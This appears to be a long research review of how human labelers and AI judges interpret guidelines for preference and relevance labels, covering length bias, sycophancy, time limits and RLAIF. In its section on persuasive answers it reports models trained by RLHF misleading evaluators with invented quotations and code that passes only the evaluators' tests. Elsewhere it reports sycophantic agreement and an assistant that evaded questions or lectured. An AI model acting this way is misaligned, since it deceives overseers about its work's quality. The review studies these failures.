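A preference for longer answers is the best-documented pattern in human labels. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) examined 14 commonly used datasets and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. In Stiennon's data, when the same model had written both summaries, labelers chose the longer one 54% to 57% of the time for Reddit posts and 62% of the time for news articles. Labelers also preferred the Reddit summaries by the project's best model to human-written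 ones about 70% of the time, or about 65% after adjusting for length.

Training can turn a mild preference in the labels into a strong one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and Goyal (2023) replaced the reward model with a reward for length alone and reproduced most of the improvement RLHF usually brings. They mainly blamed the reward models, which easily pick up on length when the labels favor it.

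Labelers who preferred longer text may have been reading their guidelines correctly. Stiennon's guideline put essence first and conciseness fifth, so it supported a labeler who chose the fuller summary. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) similarly notes that chatbot users sometimes ask for long answers and often benefit from detail. Entirely removing the link between length and reward can do harm. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), two methods that weakened the link made reward models worse at predicting labels and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favored the longer answer.

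*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) separated length from the information that usually comes with it by using a language model to rewrite answers so that the versions differed mainly in length. The padded version of a sentence about the benefits of exercise, for example, is several times longer and says little more. The researchers made similar pairs for list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. On average, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning the human vote was −0.12, so people slightly disliked these features when nothing useful came with them.

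In ordinary training data, Bharadwaj's team found the opposite for two of the same features. When only one of two answers had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, 54.4% of the time. This may be because better answers use more lists and technical terms, but people also seem to like lists for their own sake. In the rewritten pairs, reward models chose the version with a list about 90% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on about 15% of pairs, so the majority must have chosen the list in roughly three-quarters of pairs or more.

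A preference for longer answers is evidence of a misreading of the guideline only if the guideline rules out that preference and a gold label shows the shorter answer was better. Few public datasets include both the guideline and gold labels.

### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) came closer to meeting these conditions. Some crowdworkers marked specific errors in chatbot answers, while others scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. Refusals lowered the overall score the most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The people who gave overall scores had no guideline on accuracy to misread, but a chatbot trained on their scores would still learn that factual errors matter little.

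The researchers then used hidden instructions to make the models answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers without knowing about these instructions, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in those with the models' normal tone, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

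Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality. This figure is hard to interpret alone, because people may like confident answers or may perceive good answers as confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence, because under the guideline crowdworkers had to judge whether the answer was factually incorrect, yet their labels varied with its tone. They may have relied on tone instead of checking, or they may have checked and still been convinced by a confident error, and the labels would be the same in either case. The researchers knew what they were testing and admitted that their own checks were not strictly unbiased.

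Another result is harder to attribute to persuasive writing. The researchers inserted some answers that belonged to a different question. The guideline told crowdworkers to judge facts regardless of the request, so a true statement should have counted as true even if it was off topic. Crowdworkers still marked these answers as factually wrong more often. They rated the misplaced answer lower than the other one more than 97% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The researchers suspected that people form a first impression of an answer and let it influence every later judgment. If so, ratings on ten separate criteria may all reflect something close to one overall opinion.

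### Answers that agree with the user

Labelers may also reward answers that tell users they are right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analyzed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness labels that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then estimated how much each feature affected the labeler's choice when the others were equal. No feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most influential features, and truthfulness also helped.

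Sharma's team also wrote prompts around 266 misconceptions and had crowdworkers choose between an answer that corrected the user, with an explanation, and one that agreed persuasively. The team picked the best of 4,096 attempts at the agreeing answer to make it as convincing as possible. The crowdworkers mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. They couldn't look anything up and didn't hold the misconception themselves, so those who chose the false answer were probably fooled by it rather than trying to please the user.

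Flattery alone seems to have little appeal. When Bharadwaj's team rewrote answers to praise users and agree with their opinions, people chose the flattering version about half the time. *ELEPHANT* (2025) compared preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred answers offered more emotional support and used more indirect language but were no more likely to accept the user's framing of the problem. Someone asking for advice after a breakup may need some sympathy, so a labeler who rewards it could be interpreting "helpful" correctly.

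The largest recent study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user. The team used an AI model to grade how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three researchers 92% of the time. The team then took the share of cases where the preferred answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share where it agreed less.

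| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Crowdworkers | +10.6 points | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Most often, the two answers agreed with the user equally. When they differed, the more agreeable answer was chosen about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right, which is consistent with any guideline. A reward model might still learn from it to reward agreement in general.

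The figures for invalid moral or personal claims depend much more on who was choosing. Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose as if they had written the request themselves, and they only slightly favored answers that endorsed an invalid claim. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favored answers that didn't. Chatbot Arena's users, who judged answers to their own messages, favored endorsing answers by 23 points. They had no guideline and chose the answer they liked better, so misreading a guideline can't explain their preference.

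## Controlled experiments on human labelers

When existing labels fit more than one explanation, an experiment can distinguish between the explanations by changing one condition, such as the time limit, and comparing the labels. Many such experiments tested people judging search results or social media posts, so their results apply to RLHF labelers only by analogy.

### Time limits on search judgments

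Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues found in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016) that limiting the time for a judgment can improve it, and they got the best labels with 25 to 30 seconds per document. Maddalena's thesis, *Crowdsourcing Relevance*, describes the four experiments in detail. Workers in the US and India read a description of what a searcher wanted, answered a question to show they understood it, and rated eight news articles on a four-level scale from not relevant to highly relevant. Six master's students had rated the same articles for an earlier project, and the researchers used their ratings as gold labels. The table shows Cohen's kappa between the workers' labels and the gold labels.

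| Time to view each article | US workers | Workers in India |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Up to 30 seconds, free to move on sooner | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Up to 15 seconds, free to move on sooner | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Exactly 30 seconds | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Setting a maximum time made almost no difference. The clearest gain came from US workers who had to view each article for exactly 30 seconds. Without a limit, half of the judgments took about 13 seconds or less, and three-quarters took under 28. Most workers in the 30-second condition therefore probably looked for longer than they would have chosen to, so the gain may have come from the enforced minimum rather than time pressure.

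Some of it may also be chance. The 0.50 for untimed US workers is an average over the eight positions in which an article could appear, and the figures for each position ranged from 0.36 to 0.65. The two lowest were for the first two articles, when workers were probably still learning the topic, so the order of a batch can affect its labels. The untimed condition was also a separate run, and its workers may have differed from those in the other conditions.

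Even so, short time limits did not always harm labels in these experiments. Workers given up to 15 seconds did about as well as those with unlimited time. On another set of articles, kappa for US workers was 0.52 at 15 seconds, 0.51 at seven and 0.39 at three. For workers in India, it had already fallen from 0.43 to 0.36 at seven seconds. But judging whether a news article fits a topic is fairly simple, and 15 seconds is too short to research a website's reputation. Maddalena suggests that time limits suit general topics better than technical ones. Workers did worst on eye damage from ultraviolet light and on carbon monoxide poisoning.

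The last of the four experiments gives a rough test of whether haste adds random errors or pushes labels in one direction. The researchers divided the same total viewing time, 150 seconds per article, in ten ways, from 25 workers with six seconds each to three workers with 50 seconds each. Random errors mostly cancel out in a vote of 25 people, but errors that hurried people share do not. In the US, the 25 hurried workers reached a kappa of 0.54 and the three unhurried ones 0.48, which suggests that most of the errors were random. In India, the hurried workers did worse, at 0.38 against 0.49. Kappa varied erratically across the splits in between, so neither result is firm.

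### Three minutes with a persuasive answer

RLHF trains a chatbot, roughly, to win a rater's approval, which those news articles were not written to do. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people under a time limit judge the output of a chatbot trained this way.

In one task, a model picked one of two answers to a question about a passage and argued for it. The researchers hired 35 people through Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,700 words), so few people could have read a whole passage in that time. The gold labels came from groups of three to five people who had no time limit. In the other task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program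 was correct, and they could run it on their own test inputs.

The evaluators judged outputs from before and after RLHF training, without knowing which were which.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions; people's judgments of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions; votes from Chatbot Arena | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
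| Programs; passing two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models barely improved at either task, but people approved their outputs more often. The evaluators in the top row were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers. They mostly erred by approving incorrect outputs.

The evaluators had not become careless. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training. They spent slightly longer on programs after training (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. They also had a reason to be accurate, since a correct judgment on a question paid $3 and a wrong one $1.50.

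The programming task shows most clearly how the evaluators' habits became a weakness. In a pilot study, people had checked programs with two or three simple inputs, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing two simple tests. After training, its faulty programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. One such program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 27% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set, yet it would typically have failed the evaluator's first test. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and its arguments contradicted themselves less often than before training.

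Every evaluator on a task had the same time limit, so the experiment can't show how much of the damage came from haste. Given an hour, an evaluator might search the passage for an invented quotation and discover it isn't there, or might still be convinced by the argument. Giving more time to the people who produce training labels might not be enough either. The judgments behind the top row came from people told to do their best without a time limit, and the model trained on them misled evaluators about as much as the one trained on Chatbot Arena votes.

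Hurried evaluators may rely on quick checks, which would reconcile the results of Wen and colleagues with those of Maddalena and colleagues. Such checks would produce scattered errors on ordinary text, but errors in one direction on text from a model whose training had favored outputs that pass them. To test this, researchers could give some evaluators three minutes and others unlimited time, and have both groups judge outputs from before and after RLHF.

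### Examples that people copy

Guideline writers use examples to explain a rule, but readers may copy features of the examples that have nothing to do with the rule. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, looked for such copying in 14 datasets used to test language models. Crowdworkers had written the test items, mostly questions, after reading instructions with examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared a word pattern, and about 61% of the items crowdworkers wrote had the same pattern.

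This overlap could reflect the task itself, since a question about duration naturally begins with "how long". To test this, the researchers had ten graduate students write questions from two of these sets of instructions, with and without the examples. When the students saw examples, 68% of their questions about duration used "how long", compared with 38% when they didn't. On a task about working out whom a text refers to, 32% of their questions used the pattern "What is the name" with examples and 8% without. The students also used about twice as many different patterns without examples.

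Labelers judge answers instead of writing questions, so they can't copy an example's wording in this way. They can still look for the features it mentions, such as the original images in Google's casserole example. More examples won't necessarily prevent this. In five of the 14 datasets, the pattern was more common in the crowdworkers' questions than in the examples, and four of those five datasets had more examples than average.

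Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each labeler a different random sample of examples from a large and varied pool. Labelers would then be less likely to pick up the same accidental cue, so their errors would be more random and therefore less harmful in training.

### Personal views and imposed standards

To judge whether labelers followed a guideline correctly, researchers need to know whether the labelers were meant to give their own opinions. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call a guideline descriptive if labelers are meant to give their own views, and prescriptive if they are meant to apply one standard. Under a descriptive guideline, disagreement is information about people's beliefs, though it can be hard to tell from carelessness. Under a prescriptive one, it means that somebody misapplied the text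 or that the text is inadequate. InstructGPT's instructions were prescriptive, while Anthropic took a largely descriptive approach by letting crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" themselves. If a project never chooses between the two, its labels won't properly survey opinion or consistently apply a policy.

To illustrate the difference, the researchers randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

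| Question | Guidance | Agreement rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guideline | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Asking people about criteria made no visible difference unless they also had the details. People given only a short definition apparently relied on their own views, and they tended to disagree about the same posts as the people who had been asked for their views. The detailed guideline seems to have had more effect on which posts people marked than on how many they marked. Judging from the agreement figures, the rarer of the two labels made up about 20% of all labels in the first two rows and about 17% in the third.

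Without gold labels, the researchers couldn't tell whether the third group read the guideline as intended. Members of that group could also have reached the same label by applying different rules. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that labelers usually don't record which part of a guideline they relied on, so nobody can trace a label back to a rule. Asking labelers to name the rule would reveal some misreadings.

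In a study by Webber and colleagues, cited in *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012), people who judged search results made no fewer errors when they had more detailed instructions. This doesn't contradict the Twitter experiment, which measured agreement, not errors. Detail may also help most when the alternative is almost no guidance, as it was for the group with the short definition.

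### Describing a feature or finding a violation

Labels for the same item can differ depending on whether people are asked a factual question or a question about a rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Hadfield and colleagues, 2023) compared labels from people asked whether something had a certain feature with labels from people asked whether it broke a rule. According to MIT's *Study: AI models fail to reproduce human judgements about rule violations*, the team noticed the difference by accident while collecting data for a project on how models can justify their predictions.

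People may label the same item differently when asked to describe it than when asked whether it breaks a rule. If a dress code bans short skirts, someone who would describe a skirt as short may still not call it a violation, because they make allowances for a borderline length or hesitate to accuse the wearer. Models trained on descriptions of clothing found more dress code violations than models trained on people's verdicts, according to Community Jameel's *Algorithms are making important decisions. What could possibly go wrong?* Balagopalan and colleagues report that the type of question labelers are asked can affect a model's performance more than the size of the dataset.

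Chatbot developers face the same choice when they divide a broad guideline into narrow checks. Sparrow's labelers judged whether an answer broke a rule, such as the one against medical advice. If DeepMind had instead asked whether the answer mentioned a drug dose, labelers would probably have agreed with each other more often. But they would also have flagged a general explanation of how pharmacists calculate doses, which the rule's exception for general questions might allow. A chatbot trained to avoid everything they flagged would refuse more often than the labelers themselves would have wanted.

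Which labels are mistaken depends on what the rule's writers intended. If they meant the rule literally, the people who excuse borderline cases are misreading it. If they expected labelers to use discretion, the factual labels are too harsh, even though each may be accurate.

### Judging the same documents again

Search researchers often have one person judge all the documents for a topic. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested whether using a different judge would have changed the results. The topics came from TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. The person who wrote each topic had judged its documents, and two other assessors rejudged a sample of them. According to NIST, there were 14 assessors in total.

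The assessors disagreed a great deal. The author and the second assessor both chose only 42% of the sampled documents that either of them called relevant. For the author and the third assessor, the figure was 49%. Because relevant documents were overrepresented in the sample, *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates lower overlaps for all the documents, about 30% and 35%. The assessors would still have agreed on around 90% of all the documents, because everyone rejected most of them. Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, quote Voorhees's conclusion that this disagreement sets a practical ceiling for search engines. At best, an engine might find 65% of the relevant documents, with 65% of its results being relevant, because people match each other no better than that.

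Yet the disagreement hardly changed how the search engines ranked. Rankings based on different people's labels had an average Kendall's tau of 0.938, meaning about 97% of pairs of engines stayed in the same order. Each engine's score is an average over many topics, so one assessor's unusual reading of one topic has little effect.

The TREC assessors had similar backgrounds, whereas *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared judges with different levels of expertise. "Gold" judges were experts who had written the topics, "silver" judges were experts who hadn't, and "bronze" judges were neither experts nor authors of the topics. Agreement between the groups was low, and the choice of group made small but consistent differences to the engines' scores and rankings. The researchers concluded that bronze judges may not be able to replace the experts. Google's raters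 are in a similar position to the bronze judges when they rate a technical query that somebody else typed.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's test on 43 topics from a 2019 collection. Eight academics who study search judged the passages again, with two assigned to each topic, and averaged 1,125 judgments each. The topics were queries with no description of what the searcher wanted, unlike the TREC topics Voorhees used, and the scale had four levels instead of two.

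Agreement was even lower between the academics' labels and the original ones, with a kappa between 0.11 and 0.19 on the four levels. It rose to about 0.3 when the researchers reduced the scale to relevant or not. In a pilot study, the academics had used the top level for 12% of their labels, compared with 1.5% of the original ones, and they found the difference between a relevant text and a highly relevant one unclear. A developer who adds levels to get more detail may therefore mostly record differences in how people interpret those levels.

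The bare queries caused other disagreements. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one academic imagined a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect. The other imagined someone with medical knowledge who wanted specific types of this speech disorder, and rejected nearly everything. For "is cdg airport in main paris", both assumed the searcher wanted the distance or travel time, but they disagreed on whether a passage that only placed the airport near Paris was partly relevant.

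The researchers also tried specifying how to interpret the query. For three topics, the academics judged the passages again, half of them using one written description of the searcher's aim and half using another. The researchers concluded that a fixed description reduces ambiguity but that the query's wording remained the main cause of disagreement. Their evidence that a description helps is rather weak, because the reported improvements compare a harder topic with an easier one rather than the same topic with and without a description.

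Most search systems again kept their places in the ranking, with a tau of about 0.9. The main exceptions were newer systems built on large language models or trained on their output, some of which dropped markedly under the new labels. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same collection fitted some systems to the original assessors' interpretation, though they attribute part of the drop to the order in which systems received the passages. If their suspicion is right, rankings are stable mainly for systems not tuned to the labels. Voorhees's result is therefore less reassuring for RLHF, which deliberately tunes a chatbot to its labels.

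### Short tasks and long contracts

Most people in these experiments worked briefly, while InstructGPT's labelers worked for months. Parmar's students wrote a handful of questions, and Maddalena's workers judged eight articles at a time. Wen's participants worked 150 hours in total, a little over three hours each on average.

Practice would probably remove some of the errors. In Maddalena's untimed US run, average kappa was 0.39 for the first two articles and 0.54 for the other six, and a contractor on a long project does nearly all of the work after the first two items. The quick checks that misled Wen's evaluators might not improve with practice, because an evaluator who never learns that an approved program was faulty has no reason to change the test inputs.

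Wen's evaluators were also paid differently from contractors. They earned twice as much for a correct answer on the reading task, and they couldn't lose a long-term job over a mistake. Their three-minute limit matches the shortest deadline in the documents Alba described, but an evaluator with a bonus for accuracy may use the time differently from a contractor who loses pay for running over.

Drift and learning what a checker likes could hardly appear in such short tasks, because drift takes weeks to develop and people can't learn a checker's preferences without feedback. Companies that hire labelers could study both at little extra cost, since they already set the time limits and hide test questions among the real tasks. They could randomly give some labelers longer limits for a few months and compare how well each group's answers match the gold labels, provided that the test questions included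 cases on which careful readers disagree.

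## The same guideline given to people and to AI judges

Replacing human labelers with an AI judge can also serve as an experiment. If the guideline and the items stay the same, any difference in the labels comes from the change of labeler. Researchers have rarely kept both exactly the same, which limits what most of the comparisons can show.

### How human readings reach an AI judge

Human labelers' reading of a guideline can reach an AI judge by three routes.

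| Route | What the developer does | What the judge gets |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Fits a model to the labelers' choices | Their habits, including rules nobody wrote down |
| Prompting | Gives a model the labelers' text | The text, without the practice and conversations that came with it |
| Selection | Tries many prompts and keeps the one that best matches human labels | Whatever reading the labels reflect, if some wording produces it |

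Suppose labelers have come to count harm to pets as harm, although their guideline mentions only people. A model trained on their labels will probably give a low score to a response that suggests an ibuprofen dose for a limping dog. A judge prompted with the guideline might not, because the labelers settled the question in discussions that the guideline doesn't record. If a developer tries twenty prompts and keeps the one that best reproduces the labels, that prompt will tend to be one that makes the judge count harm to pets, and the developer may never learn why it matched best.

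Training a judge on human labels and selecting one by its agreement with them both rely on the labelers being right. If the labelers shared a misreading of the guideline, the judge that copies it gets the best score. Prompting a judge with only the guideline avoids this, but the judge can then misread the guideline in its own way.

### A bare question and detailed instructions

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google, 2024) reports an early test of the prompting approach. The researchers used an AI judge's labels in place of people's, a method known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). They ran the experiments in 2023 with PaLM 2, a model far weaker than today's.

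The judge received instructions, a Reddit post or conversation, and two answers numbered 1 and 2. The researchers recorded the probability that it would output each number. Because the judge tended to favor one position, they then swapped the answers, asked again and averaged the two results. They counted a match when the judge gave the higher probability to the answer a human labeler had chosen.

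One prompt only asked which answer was better. Another gave detailed instructions. For summaries, these instructions defined coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality, and resembled the ones Stiennon and colleagues wrote for their labelers.

| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 76.1% | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| Detailed instructions | 77.4% | 67.6% | 70.1% |
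| Bare question, judge reasons first | 77.5% | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Detailed instructions, judge reasons first | 78.0% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Detailed instructions and two worked examples | 76.3% | 67.3% | 71.6% |

The detailed instructions made little difference. Each task had 3,000 to 4,000 pairs, which gives each percentage a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The changes for helpfulness and harmlessness could therefore easily be due to chance. The judge had apparently already learned most of what was in the instructions for summaries. Prompting it to reason before choosing helped about as much as giving it the definitions.

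Lee and colleagues suggest that summaries benefited more because judging them is a more complex task. Another possible reason is that the helpfulness and harmlessness labels came from Anthropic's crowdworkers, who had largely interpreted those words for themselves, so there was no shared standard that a longer guideline could help a judge match.

Examples often lowered agreement. With eight worked examples, agreement on summaries fell to 69.8%. To check whether they had chosen bad examples, the researchers tried ten different single examples with the bare question, and none did better than using no example. Model size mattered much more than the prompt. Agreement was 78.0% for the largest PaLM 2 model, 73.8% for a smaller one and 62.7% for the smallest. The smallest model chose the same position after the swap 56% of the time.

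The researchers compared their best result, 78%, with the 73% to 77% agreement that Stiennon's team had found among people, and concluded that the judge did well. But they tested the judge only on summary pairs that labelers had marked with high confidence, at either end of the nine-point scale, while the human figures include close pairs. Stiennon's best labelers reached about 85% on the easiest comparisons, so the judge may well have been worse than a good labeler on the pairs it judged.

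The chatbots trained on the two kinds of labels were nevertheless about equally good. Human evaluators preferred summaries from the model trained on AI labels to the starting model's 71% of the time, compared with 73% for the model trained on human labels. When they compared the two trained models' summaries directly, they split evenly. On the harmlessness task, they rated 88% of the AI-trained model's answers harmless, compared with 76% of the human-trained model's and 64% of the starting model's. Some of the judge's disagreements with the crowdworkers may therefore have been the crowdworkers' mistakes. But these rates don't measure whether a model had become evasive.

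Another result casts doubt on using agreement with labelers to measure a judge. The researchers trained one summarization model on labels from the bare question and another on labels from the detailed instructions with reasoning. Evaluators preferred the second model's summaries 59% of the time, or 55% after adjusting for length. But the reward model used to train it matched human choices on new pairs 74.2% of the time, compared with 77.9% for the other reward model. Choosing the reward model that agreed more with labelers would have led to the worse summaries. This was a single comparison, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

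### GPT-4 with the instructions of search assessors

Microsoft researchers tested both prompting and selection. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 instructions closely based on those for trained assessors at TREC, the evaluation series that Voorhees studied. They left out the advice on staying consistent because they considered it irrelevant to a model. GPT-4 scored a document 2 if it was mainly about the topic or had vital information for a report on it, 1 if any of it would be used in the report, and 0 otherwise.

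The TREC assessors had written the queries themselves, so their labels count as gold labels for these invented searches. The researchers sampled 3,000 pairs of queries and documents and merged the two levels of relevance into one. They tested all 32 combinations of five optional parts of the prompt, and agreement with the assessors' labels, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.20 to 0.64.

| Addition to the prompt | Average change in kappa |
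|---|---|
| Separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the overall score | +0.21 |
| A paragraph on which documents the searcher would accept | +0.06 |
| A sentence describing what the searcher wanted | +0.01 |
| "You are a search quality rater" | −0.04 |
| A request to simulate five raters | −0.13 |

The paragraph on acceptable documents settled some ambiguities. For a query about the Hubble telescope's achievements, it ruled out pages that covered only faults and repairs. But it helped much less than asking for separate scores for topic match and trustworthiness, even though the prompt didn't define those terms any further. The researchers think separate scores helped because the judge worked in steps, regardless of which aspects it scored.

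Giving GPT-4 the role of search quality rater made it agree less with the human assessors. The researchers had included this phrase, which Google's guideline uses, as a shorthand for that guideline and the public discussion around it. The phrase may have brought Google's ideas about page quality into GPT-4's judgments, while the assessors had worked from other instructions. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

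They then rewrote the best prompt's instructions in 42 ways without meaning to change the task. Kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. The original prompt defined a 0 as "not relevant, should never be shown for this query", while one paraphrase defined it as "no match". That paraphrase scored 0.72, against 0.64 for the original, and the researchers couldn't tell from the wording which versions would do well or why.

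By comparison, two groups of trained assessors had a kappa of 0.52 on a similar collection. Depending on which paraphrase of the prompt they used, a developer could have concluded that GPT-4 was slightly worse or much better than a second assessor. The version closest to the assessors' own instructions did not reproduce their labels best, so giving an AI judge the same text doesn't guarantee that it will interpret it the same way.

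Selecting the best paraphrase of the prompt was fairly safe. The researchers repeatedly split the documents in half at random, chose the best paraphrase on one half and tested it on the other. The chosen paraphrase beat the original prompt in 989 of 1,000 trials. But this shows only that a prompt chosen this way will keep matching the same assessors on similar documents.

GPT-4 was also stricter than the assessors: it labeled 44% of the documents irrelevant, while they labeled 33% irrelevant. The assessors agreed with 94% of its "relevant" labels and 68% of its "irrelevant" labels. Some other AI judges instead inflate relevance scores.

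### Labels from the person who searched

Thomas and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with the people who labeled results for Microsoft's search engine, Bing. They used labels from real searchers, who marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search. The searchers were employees and contractors going about their normal work, and members of the public who sent feedback. The collection had about 2.5 million pairs of better and worse results in around ten languages.

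| Who labeled | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft staff, mainly scientists and engineers | +24% | 8 times |
| The best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One-twentieth |

The researchers could reach this conclusion only because the searchers knew what they had wanted. If the researchers had treated the crowd workers' labels as correct, every query that GPT-4 interpreted better than the workers did would have counted as a GPT-4 error.

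An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose one rater is wrong on 20 of 100 results and a second is wrong on 20, 15 of them the same. The two raters agree on 90 results. An AI judge is wrong on only 10, but its errors are unrelated to theirs, so it agrees with the first rater on about 74. Measured against the first rater's labels, the second rater looks 90% accurate and the judge about 74%. Measured against the searcher's labels, the second rater is 80% accurate and the judge 90%. 
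Scoring a judge against raters' labels instead of the searcher's therefore rewards it for sharing the raters' misreadings.

The Bing comparison has weaknesses as a test of whether crowd workers or GPT-4 apply a guideline better. The researchers chose GPT-4's prompt because its labels matched those of searchers, but the crowd workers' instructions probably weren't chosen that way. They published neither the prompt nor the instructions, which may have differed. They also acknowledge that GPT-4 would be less accurate on ordinary queries that lack a description of what the searcher wanted.

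Bing has used AI labels for most of its offline measurements since late 2022. Trained assessors relabel a sample every week, and staff investigate if the pattern of disagreement between the assessors and the model changes. Large changes are rare, and the investigators side with the assessors as often as with the model. When engineers retrained parts of the ranking system on the AI labels, they got about six months' worth of improvement in one step.

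### Written principles in place of labels

Search companies already had guidelines and labels to work from, but for harmful chatbot answers, some researchers preferred to write new principles. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant to be harmless without any human labels for harm. One of their reasons was speed. If a developer changes the goal, human labels made under the old guideline go out of date, but the developer can edit the list of principles and have the model label everything again.

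They also wanted to fix a fault in their earlier assistant, which often evaded difficult questions. Crowdworkers had marked the more harmful of two answers, which was rarely the evasive one. The new assistant was supposed to explain its objections instead of evading the question. The experiment didn't show whether an AI judge reads a guideline better than people do. Lee and colleagues point out that it never directly compared AI with human feedback, and the researchers still used human labels for helpfulness.

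Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI more explicitly blamed the instructions. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, they wrote that safety labels collected without precise instructions can make a model too cautious or give it an undesirable style, such as a judgmental one. If a guideline tells labelers to prefer refusals of dangerous requests but doesn't mention tone, each labeler must decide whether a lecture makes a refusal better or worse. A labeler who prefers stern refusals because they seem safer isn't breaking any instruction, and a model trained on those labels learns to lecture.

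The researchers filled such gaps with explicit rules, for example that refusals should not be judgmental. A language model graded answers by these rules, and the method needed only a small amount of human data. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness (an F1 score, on which 100 is perfect), the resulting model scored 97.1, against 91.7 for one trained on human feedback. Some of this gain probably came from writing down what had been left to labelers, and people given the same rules might have achieved part of it too. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of clearer rules from the effect of using an AI judge.

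### Human labels inside AI judges, and AI inside human labels

Developers also use human labels to build automatic judges. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers had people label a set of answer pairs under a strict protocol. Before an AI judge labeled a new pair, the researchers searched this set for similar pairs and put them in the prompt with the human choices. This method mixes the training and prompting routes.

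They measured the effect by training reward models on the resulting data. Filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Adding the human examples to the prompt improved on this by 0.9 points, and filtering by people raised the score by 2.3.

The people had an advantage over the judges only when they had help. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score by 0.4 points, within the range of chance. With notes on each pair, including a guideline written for that pair, they raised it by 1.1 points. With the full protocol, which required a web search for factual claims and allowed them to consult chatbots, they raised it by 3.2 points. A language model had drafted the notes and guidelines, so although the protocol banned relying entirely on a chatbot, these human labels clearly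 reflect some AI interpretation.

Human labels can also help a judge apply a guideline where its wording is vague. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) tested how well AI judges could tell whether an agent had leaked private details or left out details that its task needed. Careful people disagree about which omissions matter. When the researchers showed the judges other people's annotations for the same prompt, average agreement (kappa) with the researchers' own gold labels rose from 0.45 to 0.59 for leaks and from 0.29 to 0.47 for omissions. The judges also agreed more with each other.

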